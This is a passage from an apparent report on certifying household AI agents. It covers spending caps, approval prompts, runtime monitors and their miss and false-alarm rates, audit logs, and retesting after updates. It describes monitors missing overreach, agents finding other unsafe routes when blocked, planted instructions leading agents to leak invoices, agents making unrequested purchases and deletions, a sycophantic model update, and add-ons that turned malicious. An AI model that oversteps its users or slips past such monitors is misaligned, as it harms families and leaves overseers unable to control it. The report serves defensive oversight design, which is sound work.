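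*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the program that allows or blocks the agent's actions, rather than the agent's plan. A language model turns a plain-English request into a small policy program, *p*, and a list of conditions. A verifier then tries to prove {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}, which means that if *C*pre holds before *p* runs, *C*post will hold afterwards. For the spending cap, suppose the family has spent *s* dollars this month and the agent wants to pay *a* more. The proof would show that *p* never returns "allow" when *s* + *a* is greater than 200. The harness then runs *p* before each payment, whatever plan the payment belongs to.

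The proof doesn't cover the numbers that go into *p*. VeriGuard uses a language model to extract them from the agent's data, and if that model reads $1,900 as $190, *p* will approve the payment and the proof will still be valid. A spending cap should therefore take the amount directly from the payment request.

The rule can also be a bad translation of what the user meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A certifier could avoid most of this risk by having experts write a few standard rules, such as rules on payments and deletions, and using them for every agent.

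### Confirmation, and approval by habit

No rule can determine whether a $150 tent is a sensible purchase. For decisions like this, the harness can stop and ask the family. The auditor checks which actions require approval and whether the harness takes the details it shows from the actual tool call rather than the model's description of it. If the call changes after approval, the harness should ask again. The remaining risk is that people approve harmful actions by mistake.

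Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline looks like habit, although the testers had nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic published the result while promoting auto mode as a replacement for these prompts.

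Yan's study is closer to the family's situation. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven actions 40.3% of the time.

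Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81.4% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked them about. Perhaps setting the rules made them trust the agent more, but the study wasn't designed to show why, and Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random. Asking about every action blocked the most overreach of the three designs Yan compared, which supports using ordinary prompts. But an agent that does 20 tasks in a day would usually ask more than 18 questions.

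Blocking 60% of unwanted actions is also a modest gain for certification. If an agent attempts an unwanted payment in one of every 1,000 tasks, confirmation that blocks 60% of them would reduce the rate to about one in 2,500. If it blocked 13.6%, the share Anthropic measured, the rate would be about one in 1,160.

Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. Nothing in that question looks wrong. The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests:

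| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

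The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the best prompt let through about a quarter of the harmful requests, and people would probably be less alert at home, where nearly every request is legitimate.

Prompts that are too frequent may also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

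One remedy is to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, as some products described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) already do. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they evidently read them, though they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings when it can't. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the agent to stop asking.

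### How tight the limits should be

Tight limits make an agent much easier to certify. With a $200 cap on the card and a mail bin that the agent can't empty, an auditor can state the most the family could lose from the card in a month and how long they would have to recover deleted mail, without estimating how often the agent fails.

The objection is that people want an agent because it can handle things they didn't foresee. The drop in completed tasks under CaMeL supports this, and blocking actions one at a time can be worse. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey rates most of the field's evidence as very uncertain.

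Users also loosen limits that get in their way. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

Some limits restrict the user much more than others, though. Few families would notice a bin that keeps deleted files recoverable or a sensible spending cap, so a certifier could require both and forbid the agent to change them. A fixed list of websites would stop the agent from finding a cheaper campsite elsewhere, and a plan written in advance might fail if the campsite turned out to be full. For tasks like these, a measured failure rate is probably a better basis for the certificate than a strict limit.

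Privacy is the hardest case because it has no equivalent of a spending cap. One email can reveal a diagnosis, so limiting the number of emails would not prevent that. The agent also needs to read private mail and write to new people to do much of its work. A workable compromise might let the agent write freely to saved contacts but hold any attachment for a new recipient until a parent has opened the file. This would interrupt the family far less often than asking about every message.

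## Runtime monitoring: what must be watched after installation

A harness can hold an attachment until a parent has opened it only if a runtime monitor detects that the agent is about to send one. Fixed limits address dangers that can be specified in advance, such as spending more than $200 a month. A monitor can also catch harm within those limits, such as a $64 purchase that nobody wanted.

### One purchase, step by step

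Suppose a parent tells the household agent to "order the same printer ink as last time". The usual shop has sold out, so the agent prepares to pay $64 to a shop the family has never used.

The harness logs each proposed payment before any money moves. A useful entry includes the parent's request, the shop, the amount, the delivery address, the time and the web page that gave the price. Logging takes little time or storage. For *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) built software that logs what passes between the parts of an agent. A typical action took 22 millionths of a second to record and about 700 bytes to store.

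Fixed rules check the entry next. Ordinary code can compare $64 with the spending cap, look for the shop among past sellers and confirm that the parcel will go to the family's address. Dantas and colleagues report that one such system takes only milliseconds to check each rule. The rules can use anything in the log, including earlier entries, but they can't determine whether the parent would mind a different shop. Most purchases from familiar shops would go straight through. This shop is new, so the rules send the payment to a second model for review.

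The second model judges whether the parent's request covers this payment. Its designers have to decide what else it may read. In Anthropic's auto mode, the checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has opened. According to Anthropic, this prevents the agent from persuading the checker to make a bad decision and keeps planted instructions away from it. However, the checker can't tell whether the $64 was for one cartridge or four unless the payment request includes that detail. Each judgement uses thousands of tokens and probably takes a second or more, which hardly matters for one order of ink but would be irritating at every click.

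The harness then allows the payment, holds it or blocks it. If it holds the payment, a parent has to decide, and the ink may sell out in the meantime. If it blocks the payment, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent can look for another seller. Auto mode handles blocks this way, and involves the user only after three in a row or 20 in one session.

### How well monitors work in tests

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but the evidence for it is thin. For example, they report a 65.37% cut in unsafe behaviour by "household agents". *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested embodied agents, the kind that would control a robot doing housework, rather than agents like our family's.

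One monitor uses records of earlier runs to count how often an agent moved from one state to another, such as from "stove off" to "stove on". From these counts it estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a set threshold. When the monitor intervened by prompting the agent again, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37% and the agents completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without it. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The method depends on experts describing the dangerous situations as a small set of states, which is easier for an agent working in a kitchen than for one managing an inbox.

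*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the review's other prominent finding, that agents rarely finished a task both safely and correctly even when a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In the study, two small open models dealt with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A checking model rejected actions that broke the company's rules, and the agent could then try again. The 94% figure comes from a single setting, with one of the two models working for the shop.

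The original results give only limited support to the review's explanation that blocked agents found other unsafe routes, because the agents did just as badly without a monitor. They completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks both safely and correctly without one, depending on the setting, and between 0% and 4.7% with the checker that knew the company's rules. Much of the trouble was that the agents made up customer details instead of asking for them. The monitor therefore didn't cause the low success rate, but it didn't raise it much either. The monitor and an added planning step together increased token use to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the original level.

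Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence behind both findings "Very Low", their lowest rating and the one they give seven of the field's nine main claims. It means they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Delay is also poorly documented. The review lists five of six monitoring systems as not quantifying it, although Wang and colleagues do report a delay of under 50 milliseconds for theirs with the household agents. None of the 38 studies reports how much monitoring slows down a whole task.

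Anthropic has published figures for a monitor in actual use, though they come from programming and Anthropic sells the monitor. In an early version of auto mode, a quick check flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and a slower check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4%. Together, the two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A household checker could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the camping trip" as consent to a non-refundable deposit.

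Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6%. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

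### Fixed rules first, then a model

Checking every action with a second model is expensive, and fixed rules alone miss harm that nobody anticipated. In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and Xu combined the two methods in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Their monitor used rules to flag suspicious actions, and a model then judged each one using the record of what the agent had done so far. Another model wrote the rules and improved them over five rounds by studying the monitor's mistakes.

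They tested the result on 149 recorded runs of simulated office work, 81 of them unsafe:

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules first, before improvement | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules first, after improvement | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

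The token savings are large and probably real. The drop in false alarms is less certain, since it is only from eight safe runs flagged to four. On another set of runs, the improved version flagged 24.2% of the safe ones.

The detection rate also depends on how refusals are counted. In 14 of the 59 unsafe runs that the improved version detected, the checking model never gave a verdict that would have flagged the run. The provider's safety filter had refused to process the record, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Without the refusals, the detection rate might have been as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in a product, because otherwise an unchecked action would go through. A certifier should still count refusals separately, since a change to the provider's filter could remove those detections.

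Based on the token counts in the table, monitoring a household agent that does 600 tasks a month would use about 8.8 million tokens a month if rules are applied first, and 28.7 million if a model checks everything. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that is about $9 or $29 a month, for a product that may cost $20. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for auto mode's checks in August. This is good for users, but a vendor that pays for the checks can save money by doing fewer of them. The certificate should therefore state which kinds of action the monitor always checks.

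Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than expected.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, 100 would be harmful. The monitor would flag 95 of those and about 9,999 harmless actions, so about one alarm in 106 would be real.

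If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms per million actions, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

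If each of the household agent's 20 daily tasks takes ten actions, the family would get about two false alarms a day and a true one every seven or eight weeks. The parents would have dismissed more than 100 false alarms before the true one arrived. They might well dismiss that one too, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

One remedy is to raise alarms only for actions that could do serious harm, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to new people. Suppose these make up 2% of all actions and include all 100 harmful ones:

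| What the monitor checks | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 actions | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All 1,000,000 actions | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| The riskiest 20,000 | 1% | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| The riskiest 20,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 20 | 83% |

In practice, the monitor would miss some harm because it would fall outside the riskiest 2%. But a parent who knows that one alarm in three is real has good reason to read each one.

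The other remedy is to let the agent deal with most alarms. Based on auto mode's early figures, a monitor would raise about 4,000 false alarms per million actions and catch 83 of the 100 harmful ones. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one interrupted someone. In auto mode, the agent usually just makes one more attempt after a false alarm, and the user never hears about it.

### The family's alarms and logs

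A company can send alarms to a security team that works around the clock. In a household, it would usually be better to alert the person who gave the agent the task than the account owner, who is the obvious recipient but may be asleep. An alarm to the account owner could also reveal something private, such as a birthday present one parent is buying the other or a teenager's question to the agent about a clinic. The alarm should usually go to a second adult only for large or irreversible actions that the family has chosen in advance. If nobody answers, the harness should cancel the action.

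The vendor needs some of this information too, because a planted email that reaches thousands of families looks like an isolated incident to each one. The vendor could collect the type of alarm, the tool involved and a fingerprint of the suspicious text. Matching fingerprints would show that many families had received the same message, without revealing the rest of their mail.

A full log is much more revealing, since it can contain everything the agent has read. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes (fingerprints that only someone with a secret key can compute) and keeping the full text separately in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Screenshots are harder to protect because an auditor needs the picture itself. A thousand full screenshots also fill hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for a thousand text records. Cropping screenshots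 to the relevant part of the screen saves space and hides some of what else was open.

A certificate should say who may read the full text. When Anthropic compared the flagged sessions, it used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis, and a model did the grading. A stricter rule would suit a family's mail, under which the vendor's staff could open the text only for a particular incident and with the family's permission, and the log would record each time they did.

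Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but makes it impossible to investigate problems discovered late. Anthropic found Haiku's false police tip after 72 days, when logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted. Records showing where an agent's memory came from should be kept as long as the memory itself, because a planted sentence that the agent saved in January could affect a purchase in June.

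Some of the monitoring could run on the family's phone or computer, because logging and fixed rules need little computing power. The second model is harder to move onto the device. Auto mode's early checker ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and Zhang and colleagues used Sonnet 5.5, both of which run in data centres. A smaller model might fit on a phone, but a certifier would have to measure its detection rate separately.

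For a hosted agent, running checks on the phone adds little privacy, since the vendor's servers already process the mail. It could still give the family a safeguard that the vendor can't switch off, for example if every payment needed a key stored on the phone. For an agent like OpenClaw that runs at home, local checks could keep private mail out of a monitoring company's hands. The log would then need to be stored where the agent can't change it.

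The app should tell the family in ordinary words what happened. A message such as "Payment of $64 on hold because you have never bought from this shop. Nothing has been charged" is more useful than a risk score. A weekly list of payments, deletions and messages to new people would help a parent notice harm that the monitor missed. The app should also show clearly when monitoring is off or has failed.

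### Testing the monitor

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that certification should accept evidence from monitoring a system in use alongside the traditional kinds. A certifier can rely on such evidence only after checking that the monitor works.

The most direct way to check the live monitor is to plant test events. The certifier would set up ordinary-looking household accounts with dummy cards, have the agent attempt harmful actions at random times, and count how many the monitor catches. The vendor shouldn't know which accounts are tests. If the monitor caught all 59 of 59 independent events, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5%, by the same calculation as for attack attempts. Because a monitor that blocked everything would also get a perfect score on these events, the certifier should mix in harmless ones that look similar, such as buying ink from a new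 shop with the parent's explicit approval.

Planted events also show roughly how many incidents are missing from the vendor's own counts. AISI used examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to evaluate a monitor, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss cases. If a household monitor catches 80% of planted events and finds 40 harmful actions in a month, the real number is probably nearer 50, provided the planted events resemble the real ones.

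The certifier must also test whether the log is complete. Suppose the parent said on Monday not to spend more than $50 on ink. By Thursday the conversation has grown long, so the harness replaces the older part with a summary that omits the limit, and the agent pays $64. A log of tool calls would show an ordinary payment, so an auditor would need a record of the summary to discover what went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

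Reconstructing a failure from these records is called trace auditing, and its success depends on what the software recorded. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 of 240 test runs, including lost instructions and approvals that the agent used twice. Logs of tool calls alone were enough to detect 16.7% of the faults, while records of everything that passed between the agent's parts were enough to detect 98.3%, with no false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults of the kinds their records were designed to capture, so real faults will probably be harder to find. But the difference is large enough to justify requiring the fuller records.

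Incomplete logs also cause false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which a monitor checked recorded runs and flagged 29.3% of the harmless ones because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which evaluates monitoring on recorded runs, concludes that rules about an agent's history need reliable records of where its data came from.

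The certifier can find missing entries by comparing the log with records the agent doesn't control, such as the dummy card's statement and the shop's order history. Every payment on the statement should have an entry in the log. Altered entries are easier to find if each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, because changing or deleting an entry then causes a mismatch with the fingerprint in the next one. The certifier can delete an entry from a copy of the log and check that the vendor's software reports the mismatch.

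The certifier should also disconnect the checking model and see what happens. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, an action that the checker had rejected three times in a row went ahead so that the run could continue. This happened in only 28 runs and was reasonable in an experiment, but a household agent should hold the action.

Finally, the certifier should measure how long the agent takes to stop, from when the monitor raises an alarm or a parent presses "stop" to the last action that reaches the outside world. The stop control should cut off the agent's access to mail and payments directly, because a model may ignore an instruction to stop. If the agent is sending an email every two seconds and takes 30 seconds to stop, it will send 15 more emails. The certificate should give both the stopping time and the number of actions the agent can take in that time.

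## Updates, drift and withdrawal of the certificate

The vendor can release a new version of the household agent the day after a laboratory measures its attack success rate. The family will often want the new version, since it may fix a security fault, but the measurements were made on the old one. A certifier therefore needs rules for how much an agent may change before it loses the mark, and a way to protect people who already have an agent that has lost it.

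### What can change, and who can see it

Reviewers can identify a file by its hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if a single character does. By checking the hash or a digital signature, the harness can refuse any skill that differs from the reviewed copy. But much of an agent can change without altering a file on the family's computer:

| What changes | Example | Who can see it | Does a hash on the family's computer catch it? |
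|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor switches to a newer one | The vendor and its model supplier | Only if the model runs on that computer |
| System prompt | The vendor adds a line asking for shorter answers | The vendor | No, if it sits on a server |
| Harness | An update changes a default setting | The vendor, or anyone if the code is open | Yes for installed code, no for server code |
| Tool description | A shop rewrites the text that tells the model what its tool does | The shop and the harness | Only if the harness keeps a copy to compare |
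| Skill | The publisher issues a new version | The publisher, the marketplace and the user | Yes |
| Remote content | A price list on a website changes | The website's owner, and the harness when it reads the list | No |
| Memory | The agent notes that the family accepts non-refundable tickets | The vendor, and the family if the app shows it | No, because memory is supposed to change |

Changes on servers are the hardest for outsiders to see. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that a hosted model can start to behave differently while its version and web address stay the same. A company using the model can't tell whether the supplier changed the model, its safety rules or its servers, or whether the difference is due to chance. In the researchers' small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They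 suspect a silent change to the servers, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain it.

A certifier could require the vendor to log a hash of the model, system prompt and harness at every release. An auditor could then find unreported changes, as long as the servers run the files that were hashed.

### A fixed skill whose advice could change

Remote content can change what a skill does while its hash stays the same. Unit 42 found a financial-advice skill on ClawHub called money-radar, which compared banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions made the agent download referrals.json before answering any financial question. The file listed about 60 products in eight categories and gave each product a link that tracked referrals for commission. The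 skill instructed the agent to always use those links.

Suppose the publisher edits the file on Thursday to favour a money-transfer service that pays a higher commission. If a parent asks the household agent on Friday for a cheap way to send money abroad, the agent would recommend that service and present the recommendation as expert advice. Neither the family nor ClawHub would receive an update to review, and the skill's hash and signature would still match.

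Unit 42 recommends monitoring outgoing traffic and comparing each connection with the skill's documentation. This would expose a skill that contacts an undocumented address, but it would miss money-radar, whose instructions named the address. A certifier would also have to download the remote file at random times and see how the recommendations changed. Banning remote files isn't practical, because a skill that books campsites needs today's prices. The certificate could instead require skills to disclose commissions and require the harness to treat remote files as untrusted text.

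### Approved add-ons that turned harmful

A hash detects when an add-on has changed, but someone still has to review the new version. The Hacker News (2026) describes QuickLens, a Chrome extension with 7,000 users that let people search for what was on their screen. Its developer offered it for sale two days after publishing it in October 2025, and its ownership changed on 1 February 2026. On 17 February the new owner released an update that kept the search function working. The update also removed browser protections against hostile web pages and made the extension contact an outside server every five minutes for code to run on every page the user opened.

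A static audit would have found only a function that creates images, because the harmful code never appeared in the extension's files. As with the apps WIRED investigated, the owner could also have waited until after a review to send the harmful code.

ShotBird, a screenshot extension from the same developer, also became harmful after it changed owners. Google had given it a "Featured" badge in January 2025. In August 2026 Google announced that it would end these badges. Bay (2026) explains in *Chrome Web Store updates* that higher standards for all extensions had made the badge a less meaningful sign of quality. A certifier should suspend its approval of any add-on that changes owners until someone has reviewed the new owner and their first update.

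Some attackers wait much longer. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) reports on the group ShadyPanda, whose extensions worked normally while they gained users and then received harmful updates in mid-2024. Together, the extensions had more than 4.3 million installations. Google had previously validated one of them, Clean Master, as safe.

A long list of harmless versions is poor evidence that a publisher can be trusted, because an attacker can produce one in days. In September 2025 someone impersonating the email company Postmark published postmark-mcp, a tool that lets agents send mail. According to Postmark, the impersonator "built trust over 15 versions" before version 1.0.16 began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. Snyk, a security company, dates the first version to 15 September and the harmful one to no later than 17 September.

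### Vendors' own mistakes

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, an excessive eagerness to please. The problem may have come from combining several changes that each looked beneficial alone.

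OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The same fault would be more dangerous in a household agent, which could use a saved card to act on the impulse.

A year later, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes outside the model:

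- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen.
- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model carried on without remembering why it had chosen its earlier steps.
- On 16 April it added limits on the length of answers to the system prompt.

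The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the length limits either. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

### What quarterly tests miss

AIUC-1 requires new tests at least every three months. If a vendor releases a version every week and the laboratory tests once a quarter, up to 12 of the 13 versions go untested. Some products change faster. Claude Code advanced 15 version numbers in ten days, from 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April.

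If a lasting fault is equally likely to arrive in any of the 13 weekly releases, it will wait six weeks on average for the next test. The household agent would do about 840 tasks in that time. Quarterly tests would probably miss short-lived faults completely. If the laboratory tests on a random day in a 91-day quarter, the chance that a fault is present that day is its duration divided by 91:

| Fault | Approximate duration | Chance of being present on test day |
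|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 4 days | 4% |
| postmark-mcp's hidden copying, until its removal from the store | 8 days | 9% |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | 34 days | 37% |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | 16% |
| Claude Code's length limits | 4 days | 4% |

### How many runs it takes to notice a change

Testing every release would close these gaps, but small changes in the failure rate take many runs to detect. Suppose the certified version fails in 1% of tasks, and the certifier wants to know whether a new version fails in 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. If the two failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs needed for each version is roughly:

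*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and their sum squared is 7.84. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 280 runs of each, while detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000.

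The certifier can reuse its runs of the certified version, but it must run each new release. It should compare every release with the certified version, because comparing each release only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. If each of 12 updates raised the failure rate by a relative 6%, for example from 1% to 1.06%, no single increase would stand out, but together they would roughly double the rate.

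A vendor could also run too few tests, find no significant difference and call the result a pass. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after updates, prevents this by adding an "inconclusive" verdict. A new version passes only if the test finds no significant worsening and had enough power to detect one. It fails if the worsening is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Any other result is inconclusive, and a certifier should then run more tests.

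### What a small set of tests can still catch

A regression suite, a fixed set of a few hundred tasks, can catch abrupt changes. If the harness has always required confirmation before a payment and an update removes that step, a single run may reveal the change. If an update makes one scenario fail half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a small, fixed test suite, including past failures, whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents change. The new version must still obey the rules, for example by refusing what it should refuse and not leaking private data, but its wording may differ.

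Certifiers should compare these results scenario by scenario. If an update repairs five of 100 scenarios and breaks five others, the average stays the same, even if the new failures all involve payments. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a change in one patient's score exceeds measurement error. The paper treats each test item like a patient and repeated runs like repeated measurements.

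*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining, asking a person or acting. This would detect the change if the household agent now buys from unfamiliar shops when it used to ask first. It would miss an agent that still buys but has started choosing worse shops, because the type of outcome is the same.

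A fixed test suite can still miss new kinds of fault, as the evaluations of GPT-4o and Claude Code did. *RADE* recommends adding new cases at each update.

### Freezing a version, or retesting after changes

The simplest rule is to certify one frozen version. The vendor would keep the same model, prompt and harness while the certificate lasted, so the test results would still apply to the product. But the family would also keep every security fault discovered during that time. OpenClaw had 602 security advisories in three and a half months, so a frozen copy would soon be dangerous. Websites, attackers and the agent's memory would also keep changing while the software stayed the same. Freezing is more practical for a few months at a time, with an exception for security repairs.

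Another option is to let the vendor update the agent but require new tests after certain changes. For the household agent, the triggers might be:

| Change | What the certifier requires |
|---|---|
| New model | Full behavioural tests, including new attacks |
| New system prompt, tool description or default setting | Regression suite and fresh cases before release |
| New power, such as bank transfers | A separate certificate for that power |
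| Add-on with a new owner or wider access | Review of the owner, the package and its remote content |
| Urgent security repair | Regression suite before release, full tests soon afterwards |

This relies on the vendor to report changes and judge their importance. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle". A certifier could check for unreported changes by running a short test every night from ordinary customer accounts. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved, says that in 2024 it proposed nightly tests to detect a cloud supplier changing a model without notice.

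Chishti and colleagues suggest that companies using a hosted model set a minimum result for each kind of risk and review any update that falls short before adopting it. This works only if the company can stay on the old version. If the supplier changes the model at the same address, customers will already be using the new version when the company learns of a problem. The household agent's vendor would need a contract that guarantees advance notice and continued access to the old model while it tests the new one.

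### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some future changes along with the original product. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its current guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. The plans are optional. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test, and none may take the device outside its intended use. The manufacturer also states whether updates will be automatic and whether all devices will get the same ones.
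2. It writes a protocol for developing and testing each change. This covers training data, separate test data, retraining, performance targets and the way updates will reach users. The manufacturer has to set the targets before it sees the results.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.
4. FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the two sides can revise it together. If problems remain, FDA may still approve the device after the manufacturer withdraws the plan.
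5. When the manufacturer later makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version meets the targets, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it without a new application. FDA recommends telling users what changed and how the device now performs.
6. A change outside the plan may require a new application. Changing the plan itself generally does.

In a January 2025 webinar, FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan allowed the manufacturer to make detection faster if accuracy stayed above a set level. A retrained version processed images 20% faster with statistically equivalent performance, so it needed no new application. The manufacturer also wanted to use the system with a different dose of its imaging drug, which did require an application because the plan didn't cover it.

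A plan for the household agent could let the vendor adopt a newer model from the same supplier if unauthorised purchases did not rise significantly across 2,300 shopping tasks, new attacks succeeded no more often than before, and every payment limit still worked. The plan would not cover adding bank transfers. The hard part would be defining the agent's intended use, as with "intended scope" in AIUC-1.

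The plan also needs a rule for any language model that grades the tests. If the laboratory updates this judge and the vendor updates the agent at the same time, either update could have changed the score. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for validating such judges. A certifier could have each new judge grade old recordings first and compare its verdicts with the earlier ones.

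FDA is still considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invited comments until 19 October 2026 and proposed no change of policy. According to Innolitics, the paper suggests repeating the original tests on a modified device and asks how to handle changes that the model's developer initiates. It also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

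Innolitics strongly favours this trade and expects it to save manufacturers money. A consumer certifier could accept the trade for calendar entries and draft emails, but it makes less sense for permanent deletions and payments.

### Incident reports and suspension

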